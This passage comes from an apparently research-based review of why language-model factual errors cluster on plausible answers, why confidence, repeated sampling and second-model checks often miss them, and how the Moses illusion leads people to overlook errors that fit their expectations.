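Gemini was used to write 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question includes one fact that rules out one of the two. Gemini had the lowest error rate, 2.5%, but may have benefited from writing the questions. DeepSeek without extended reasoning had the highest, 37%. More reasoning cut Claude's rate from 24% to 6%, but GPT-5.2's only from 12% to 10%.

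Separate questions tested whether each model could supply the deciding facts. Claude answered both of these questions correctly in 61% of the cases it got wrong with little reasoning. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong.

Every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which was the case in 61% of the questions. With little reasoning, Claude erred on 17% of those questions and 34% of the others. This may be because a model has more facts about famous people, including the fact that rules them out. Hu and colleagues suspect that narrower associations, such as those between a person and an award or institution, cause the errors, but they did not measure how often these associations occur in training text. Their results are strong evidence that a model can err even when it has the facts it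 needs, but much weaker evidence that frequency in training text determines which error it makes.

The same team also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices. In one, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on such questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

### Probable outputs in tasks with fixed answers

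Some of the earliest evidence came from tasks in which the prompt fully determines the answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained to continue text would do better when the correct output was probable text. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

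The wrong outputs often look more ordinary than the right ones. GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears much more often in text. When it decoded a cipher whose message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". These are reasoning errors, not confabulations, but they show that a model can produce probable text instead of the correct answer even when there is no fact to recall.

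A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The model did better overall, but it was still more accurate when the output was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested somewhat newer models with multiple-choice questions. They changed only the wrong options for each question and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% when they picked the wrong options at random from a pool of candidates, 58.7% when all three were more popular than the right answer, and 67.3% when all three were less popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% with random wrong options to 55.4% when all three were more popular.

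Several small open models barely changed, and Gemma-2-9B improved by four points. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with little connection to the question may be easy to rule out. They also report a correlation of −0.89 between answering correctly and choosing a popular option, but this is weak evidence because if every wrong option is more popular than the right one, a model that answers wrongly must choose a more popular option.

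Questions where the right choice was "None of the above" are more informative. The other options were one popular name and two unpopular ones. The models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the right option 11%. The two unpopular names shared the remaining 55%, an average of about 27.5% each, so popularity attracted wrong choices only moderately.

All these models now have successors, so the error rates may have fallen. But the results show that the effect persisted after GPT-4 and did not disappear with longer reasoning.

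### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

Step one starts from a model that does not know the answer. On a rival account, the model often stored the fact in training but fails to retrieve it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked questions without the text, in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

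GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this test, but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. Reasoning before answering reduced these failures to 11 or 12%. Recall failures were most common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. It could directly recall 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones.

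The definitions widen this gap. A model counts as having stored a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. The surrounding text, about 100 words long, could also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. Still, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. We would expect this difference if the storage test does detect stored facts.

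Other experiments give the model a hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token. A first token also makes guessing easier, since someone told that an Olympic host city begins with "P" may think of Paris.

One test separated recall from guessing by comparing the correct first token with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and had about the same prior probability. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they had some information about the specific fact. Without the hint, they usually continued their own wrong first token even more confidently.

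*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) examines the internal calculations of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In roughly a quarter to two-fifths of failures, the researchers could identify the first token of the right answer from the model's intermediate calculations, although the model went on to choose a different token. They also averaged the model's final internal state over many questions to get a baseline preference for each token. In 67 to 82% of failures, this baseline favoured the wrong token that the model chose. It also tended to favour common tokens.

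These failures look like a prior overriding a weakly retrieved fact, but the weak retrieval mattered much more than the general advantage of common words, at least for the first token. Removing the part of the final state that tracks word frequency put the right token first in only 2 to 5% of failures. Raising the internal support for the right token to its usual level in successful answers did so in 83 to 92%.

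*Inside-Out* (2025) describes retrieval failures in which a model ranks the right answer above every wrong candidate but never generates it in 1,000 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make such improbable right answers easy to recall without adding new facts, by rewarding the rare attempts that succeed.

The rival account changes the explanation of why the model errs more than the prediction of which wrong answer it gives. If the right answer receives too little support, another answer must rank first, and the prior still helps determine which one. The account does weaken the idea that the model relies only on its prior, because partial retrieval can lead to a related fact, which may be much less common than the answer the prior makes most likely.

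### Which kinds of question produce clustered errors

Clustering is strong when many subjects share a small set of well-known answers, as with players' birthplaces. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give further examples from open models in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. A model placed the made-up building "Tedoso Hall" in the United States, and a model placed the made-up star "Bolo-03459" in the constellation Scorpius. Asked who developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, a model answered Nike.

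For each kind of question, researchers measured how well a single linear formula could turn the model's internal representation of a subject into that of its answer. This worked well for countries, constellations and manufacturers, and less well for fathers and chief executives. Where it worked well, models were more likely to answer questions about made-up subjects instead of abstaining. So these models guess most readily on questions that invite stock answers. Across 15 kinds of question about real subjects, 81% of 13,960 wrong answers were real things of the right type. These answers weren't necessarily likely ones, since any country would count when the question asked for a country.

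Clustering is weak when the correct answer differs for most subjects, as with questions about film directors, song performers, fathers and chief executives. Models often invent names for fathers and chief executives. One model said that the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin was "Salomon Menuhin". Lu and colleagues count this as implausible because they know of no such person, but a reader who doesn't know the family would see nothing odd in it. The full name is rare but its parts are likely, as with many invented references and software package names.

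Many errors in this middle group are mix-ups with related facts. *FactNet* (2026) sorts the wrong answers that models gave to 2,000 questions, 500 each on dates, relations, quantities and places. In 34% of these answers the model confused related entities with similar names, in 28% it substituted another date, and in 24% it distorted a number. The other 14% had no clear source. Such errors depend on the particular subject, so the popularity of an answer predicts them poorly.

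Wrong answers should not cluster around a common one for birthdays and other facts whose possible answers are about equally probable. Even so, wrong birthdays may not be spread evenly across the calendar, because one of the substitutions in *FactNet* replaces a person's date of birth with their date of death. A checker who vaguely remembers seeing that date may well accept it.

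## What confidence, repetition and a second model reveal

A reader who cannot look up the player's birthplace may still see signs that the answer is a guess. The answer may include "probably", the software may report a low probability for it, the model may name a different city when asked again, or a second model may disagree. Some of these signs work much better than others when a model puts most of its probability on one wrong answer.

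### Two ways to score a warning sign

Researchers score such signs with two measures. One is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, then gives five with 60% confidence and gets two right. Its accuracy is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second, so the gaps are 30 and 20 points. The groups are the same size, so the calibration error is 25 points, or 0.25.

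The second measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless sign scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the example, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong one does in 4, and the other 12 are ties, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60.

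If the developers relabelled every 90% as 60% and every 60% as 40%, the calibration error would fall to zero but the AUROC would stay at 0.60. The figures would be accurate on average, but they would not help a checker decide which answers to doubt any better than before. AUROC is the more useful measure for catching errors because it summarises the trade-off between catch rate and false alarm rate over every possible cut-off.

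### Hedges that models add unasked

Most readers see only the wording of an answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to. They put 142 factual questions to five open models and counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

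The models did hedge more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Those would be the catch rate and false alarm rate of a checker who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest. Of the rejected answers, 64% would be wrong, but so would 40% of the accepted ones. The AUROC was only 0.56.

Each question also had a version without the detail that identified its subject, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases and answered the rest, although they could only guess the subject. Their error rate rose from 39% on the full questions to 52%. Yet 27.3% of the wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% for the full questions, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned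 the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

The coding somewhat overstates the models' confidence, because the raters grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. Sadi and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning and tested no closed models.

### Asking the same question ten times

Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the wording. In the invented prior used earlier, the model gave Chicago an 8% probability and spread the rest over 81 other cities. With greedy decoding, the model outputs "Chicago" every time, in the same tone it would use for a known fact, but ten random draws would name about nine different cities on average.

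Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a method with three steps.

1. The model answers the question ten times, with random sampling.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Chicago" and "He was born in Chicago" therefore count as the same answer.
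3. A formula measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simpler version, the semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. If nine answers name one city and the tenth names another, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33.

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
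| Chicago twice, Los Angeles twice, six other cities once each | 2.03 |
| Chicago nine times and Peoria once, both wrong | 0.33 |
| The right city nine times, a wrong one once | 0.33 |

With a cut-off of 1, the method flags the scattered answers and passes the other two sets. A cut-off below 0.33 would flag the repeated "Chicago", but also the answers from the model that gets the city right. No cut-off can separate these two cases, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

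The method can therefore catch some plausible errors that a reader would accept. If greedy decoding produced "Chicago" but the ten samples gave many different answers, the reader would get a warning. The method fails when the model gives most of the probability to one wrong answer, however surprising that answer would be to a person. If nine of the ten samples wrongly named the same village in Nebraska, the method would not flag it.

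Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on open models from 2023, using trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 to 0.70 for three alternatives, one of which asked the model whether its answer was true. Some false alarms came from the grouping step. For example, one question asked when a television service launched. A model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method treated these as different answers.

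Like some other researchers, they reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. They treat consistent errors as a different problem, with causes such as false training text or faulty reasoning, and state that their method does not address it. A model that lacks a fact and names Chicago nine times in ten still confabulates in the broader sense, but their method was not designed to catch that error.

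### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. They tested how well four warning signs separate these errors from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models and two sets of questions.

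| Warning sign | Errors that vary | Errors that never vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy does badly here partly because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation, so the other rows are more informative. Token probability also becomes nearly useless, which fits the earlier finding that models often assign more probability to popular wrong answers. The classifier holds up best, but it needs access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong. Its scores also fell when Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

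Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. Each version answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, would match. (For the ten scattered cities above, if all are wrong, this chance is 4%. For nine Chicagos and a Peoria, it is 80%.)

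Turning on reasoning raised the chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model, the chance rose from 38% to 51% on open-answer mathematics problems. Many of these errors must be reasoning slips rather than confabulations, because the benchmarks consisted of mathematics and exam questions.

Reasoning also made the models right more often, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14%. As a result, majority voting, which takes a model's most common answer, did not clearly become less effective. On the mathematics set Althoubi used for the main comparison, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, with or without reasoning.

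Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote, across eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. None beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. With the smaller Qwen3 model, answers given a high probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

Agreement between samples can also make a model look far more reliable than it is. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Across all cases, an average of 89% of the samples agreed but the majority was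 right only 48% of the time, so using agreement as a confidence score gave a calibration error of 0.41.

The cheaper GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often and was slightly more accurate. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models. Opus 4.7 repeated its answers more often than Sonnet 4.6, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet. Agreement between repeated answers still correlated positively with correctness in all twelve main comparisons, though it was least informative for the model that repeated its answers most.

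### Asking a second model

A second model can expose an error only if it does not make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

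Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for anyone seeking a second opinion, because they will usually want it from another accurate model. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Doing so counted shared errors as correct, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

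*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even more overlap in newer models. It tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to identify which model was right.

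Majority voting did better than the average model, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that it does not help. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, and the vote scored nearly ten points higher. Only four models did better alone, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained by voting. However, 15 voters who were each right 75% of the time and erred independently would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The vote fell well short of that because some questions were hard for every model and because the models shared particular errors.

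Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, separated these two causes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 9 models and r = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while a simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. Items that were hard for all the models explained only about 7% of that gap.

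When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates 99.99% for independent voters. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than agreement among nine independent voters would be. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for a panel of ten open models, whose votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judges had about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed each individual judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best model matched or beat the panel.

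### How much depends on accuracy

Choosing a checker from a different company seems an obvious way to avoid shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit may be small. They consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true, and ask how often both accept a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

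both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.3. Both then accept 4% + 4.8%, or 8.8%, of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.3 reduces it to 3.7%.

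Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open models on five datasets. When they used one method to read verdicts from the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Reading internal states instead of written verdicts reduced shared errors almost entirely because the verdicts were more accurate, while the errors remained just as correlated.

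They also looked for shared errors without using an answer key. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In their illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their verdicts look like correct ones. Similarly, two models that accepted "born in Chicago" and rejected "born elsewhere" would pass the check wherever the player was born.

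On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes. On simple statements such as the number comparisons, the figure was below 3%. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on internal states to find these shared errors. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

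### Tempting options and favourite letters

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and test writers choose wrong options that will tempt people who half know the subject. Two models with little in common might therefore pick the same wrong option. The overlap figures of 60% and 87% would probably be lower if each model had to produce its own answer. Some test questions are also unfair or faulty. The hardest Colombian questions included some that relied on a document the models never received, and others whose right answer was "both" or "none".

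However, models also converge when they write the wrong options themselves. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that different models, given a question and its right answer, wrote similar wrong options, which generally did not resemble the ones people had written. The models therefore share a prior over wrong answers that doesn't come from the test writers. The difference from the human options is weak evidence against step two of the argument, which needs the model's prior to resemble the checker's. It is weak because an option written to catch out a student isn't necessarily the answer a reader would find most probable.

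Another objection is that models may agree because they prefer the same answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time, and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from general skill, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the right answer rather than the question's content. This pattern depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order. It mostly disappeared when Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four orders.

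Ali's analysis does not test whether models choose the same wrong option, because it records only whether each answer was right. Ding tested this on 46 questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models had all answered. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. Based only on how often each model favors particular answer letters, they would be expected to match 31% of the time. The result for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, with matches on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, compared with an expected 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of 12, which could have been chance.

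The samples are small, but a much larger analysis also finds that wrong choices depend on more than an option's position. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models, with a separate term for preferred positions. Knowing which wrong option a language model chose still roughly doubled the information a question gave about that model's ability.

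### When models write their own answers

Open-ended answers avoid both objections, and here the evidence for shared errors is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. The test is strict because the second model also had to repeat the error in every sample, and a larger model will answer some of the questions correctly. Still, the overlap is far below that in multiple-choice tests.

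Overlap also depends on what the models invent. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, 55% of the invented modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other inventions. *HalluScore* (2026) measured how often pairs of models hallucinated on the same questions, whether or not their answers matched. The overlap was 70% for two Qwen models but usually below 35% between GPT-5 and other models.

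Forecasting questions have no tempting options either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This is weaker evidence of similarity between the models than it seems, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters whose forecasts barely varied from question to question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

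Other results suggest a second model can help where repetition fails. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five small models on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed closely, other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong than if it was right. Ali found that two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did. Tan and colleagues improved their classifier by adding the internal states of a second model as it read the first model's answer. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

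How much a second model helps should therefore depend on the source of the error. If one model has mixed up two people with similar names, another may well not have. But if neither model has learned an obscure player's birthplace and both rank Chicago as the most likely answer, greedy decoding will produce the same wrong answer from both.

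## Why people miss errors that fit their expectations

The third step of the argument is that checkers notice errors because the errors clash with what they expect. Psychologists began testing this idea long before chatbots existed, mostly with trick questions.

### Moses and the Ark

People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark usually answer "two", even when they know that the man in the story was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and they use the name for any question in which people overlook a wrong word like this. Another example is "Who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball?"

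Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be faulty, then asked four questions like the one about Moses. People who had the relevant knowledge still gave the illusory answer 52.3% of the time, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into true-or-false statements and moved the wrong name to the start. People still accepted 26.5% of the false statements.

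In a third experiment they varied the wrong name. Names closer in meaning to "Noah" misled more people, and with "Nixon" the illusion disappeared.

Among classic experiments, this comparison of Moses with Nixon comes closest to testing likely errors against random ones. To someone who half remembers the story, Moses is a probable name for the man on the Ark. Nixon could have been drawn at random from a list of famous men. The rest of the question stays the same and people know the true answer in both cases, so the difference in how often they catch the error must come from the name.

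### Close and distant substitutes

Later experiments better show the size of the effect. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulated two decades of this research, including work by Shafto and MacKay and by Hannon and Daneman. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 200 people 20 trivia questions each, half of which contained a wrong word. One group saw close substitutes, such as Moses for Noah or Snow White for Cinderella, and the other saw more distant ones, such as Goliath for Noah or Pocahontas for Cinderella. The table gives the share of faulty questions that people caught.

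| Experiment | Close substitute | More distant substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Shafto and MacKay, 2000 | 67% | 91% |
| Hannon and Daneman, 2001 | 53–56% | 64–68% |
| Beucler and colleagues, unlimited time | 30% | 47% |
| Beucler and colleagues, five seconds and a memory task | 14% | 29% |

The overall rates differ widely between experiments, but people caught fewer of the close substitutes in every one. In Beucler and colleagues' experiment, the two groups did equally well on the sound questions, so the group with distant substitutes caught more errors without becoming more likely to reject every question. Goliath is still a biblical name, so the comparison probably understates the gap between a likely error and a random one. Shafto and MacKay used unrelated names as their distant substitutes, and their gap was the largest in the table.

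All these experiments vary how much the wrong word resembles the right one. Barton and Sanford instead kept the wrong word and changed the situation, asking people where to bury the survivors of a crash. In Büttner's table, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem when the crash involved a plane, depending on the wording, and between 73% and 93% when it involved a bicycle. People expect burials after a plane crash, so the question seems normal. This is good evidence for step three, because "survivors" is equally wrong in both versions and only the expectation changes.

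### Politeness, carelessness and pay

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the wrong name but answer "two" anyway because they can tell what the questioner meant. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Every question included the option "can't say", which the instructions explained was the right response to a question with no answer. The students still chose the illusory answer for 49% of the faulty questions and "can't say" for only 39%.

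Earlier work by Reder and Kusbit also provides evidence against the idea that people notice wrong words in questions and politely overlook them. People told to ignore wrong words answered faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to report them, though politely overlooking an error should have taken an extra step. People also didn't seem to skip the wrong words. When they read the questions one word at a time, they spent, if anything, longer on the wrong words they missed than on the ones they caught.

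Carelessness is another possible explanation, and paying people for accuracy should reduce it. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two further experiments with 613 students in total. Some students gained 30 cents for each correct response and lost 30 cents for each incorrect one, while "don't know" cost nothing. The others earned the same amount however they answered. Students paid for accuracy averaged 7.8 illusory answers out of 20, compared with 8.9 for the others. But they gave only slightly more correct "can't say" responses (9.1 compared with 8.8), a difference that could be chance. They also answered "don't know" more often (2.4 compared with 1.8), so the money mainly made students more cautious. Speckmann and Unkelbach estimate that they paid each student about €4 to prevent one illusory answer.

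Their four experiments involved 914 people in all, and the illusion appeared in every one.

### Partial matching

Partial matching is the explanation that holds up best in these tests. When people read a question, they compare it with what they remember and accept it if enough of the features agree, without checking each word.

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how this could work. In this account, memory is a network of connected ideas, and reading a word activates the ideas connected to it. Moses and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible whose stories involve water, so "Moses" activates many of the same ideas as "Noah". The question seems to match the Ark story, and the answer "two" comes to mind. "Nixon" has no connection with the Ark, so readers notice the mismatch.

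This way of reading usually helps people, because what they encounter rarely matches memory exactly. Friends change their expressions and sound different on the telephone. Kamas and colleagues cite S., a man with an exceptionally exact memory whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. S. had trouble recognising faces because, he said, they kept changing.

If matching depends on features, drawing attention to those that separate Moses from Noah should help more than drawing attention to the whole word. Kamas and colleagues tested this by putting another question just before the faulty one. People caught 59% of the errors when the earlier question was about something particular to Moses, such as which sea he parted, and 48% when it was about something Moses and Noah share, which was about the same as after an unrelated question. This method is hard to use in practice because choosing the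 earlier question requires knowing which word is wrong.

### Knowing the fact and failing to use it

Psychologists call it knowledge neglect when people have stored a fact but fail to apply it. The Moses illusion is the standard example. To check that their participants had the knowledge, Speckmann and Unkelbach later asked 200 people directly who took the animals onto the Ark, and the equivalent for every other question. People knew the right name in 73% of cases. Excluding the other cases lowered the rate of illusory answers only from 54% to 52%.

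Making the fact easier to recall does not solve the problem either. Reder and Kusbit found that studying the relevant facts just before the test made people faster and more accurate at answering sound questions but no better at catching wrong words.

Expertise helps people notice errors. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, although they were looking for gold. Students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined. A specialist reviewing a document will therefore probably catch more errors than a general reader, but will still miss some that contradict what the specialist knows.

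An overlooked error can also affect later answers. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had read a question with an error in it gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time when they later had to supply the name themselves, compared with 2.7% for the version without the error. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, also found that people reused errors they had missed, and that prior knowledge did not protect them. Similarly, a researcher writing in The Conversation reports that readers picked up false statements from stories just as often when the statements contradicted something they already knew.

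### Text that is easy to read

Besides a claim's content, how easy it is to read may also affect how closely people check it. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students the Moses question and a question about Switzerland that contained no error. Some students read the questions in a plain black typeface and others in a grey script that was harder to read. In the plain typeface group, 88% gave the illusory answer to the Moses question, compared with 53% in the script group.

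Song and Schwarz argue that people mistake ease of reading for familiarity and examine familiar material less closely. But the harder typeface also lowered correct answers to the question with no error, again from 88% to 53%. Students who found the text hard to read seem to have trusted their first thought less, whether it was right or wrong. A second experiment, with 60 students and a different question containing an error, gave similar results, although the drop in correct answers to the error-free question could have been due to chance.

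Researchers disagree about how much difficult text makes people more careful, and evidence from 92 students and two faulty questions cannot settle the matter. If difficult text does have this effect, people checking smooth prose would be less likely to notice any error, including an improbable one. That would lower catch rates overall, but would not by itself explain why people miss likely errors more often than random ones.

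### Sensitivity and criterion

A checker can catch most false claims just by being suspicious. Signal detection theory separates suspicion from the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It assumes that each claim gives the checker some sense of mismatch with what they expect, which we can treat as a number. This number varies even among true claims, because some are surprising. The checker flags a claim when the number exceeds a fixed cut-off, called the criterion.

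Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average mismatch of false claims and that of true claims, measured in standard deviations. If the numbers follow a bell curve with the same spread for true and false claims, researchers can calculate it from two observed rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A checker who lowers the criterion raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

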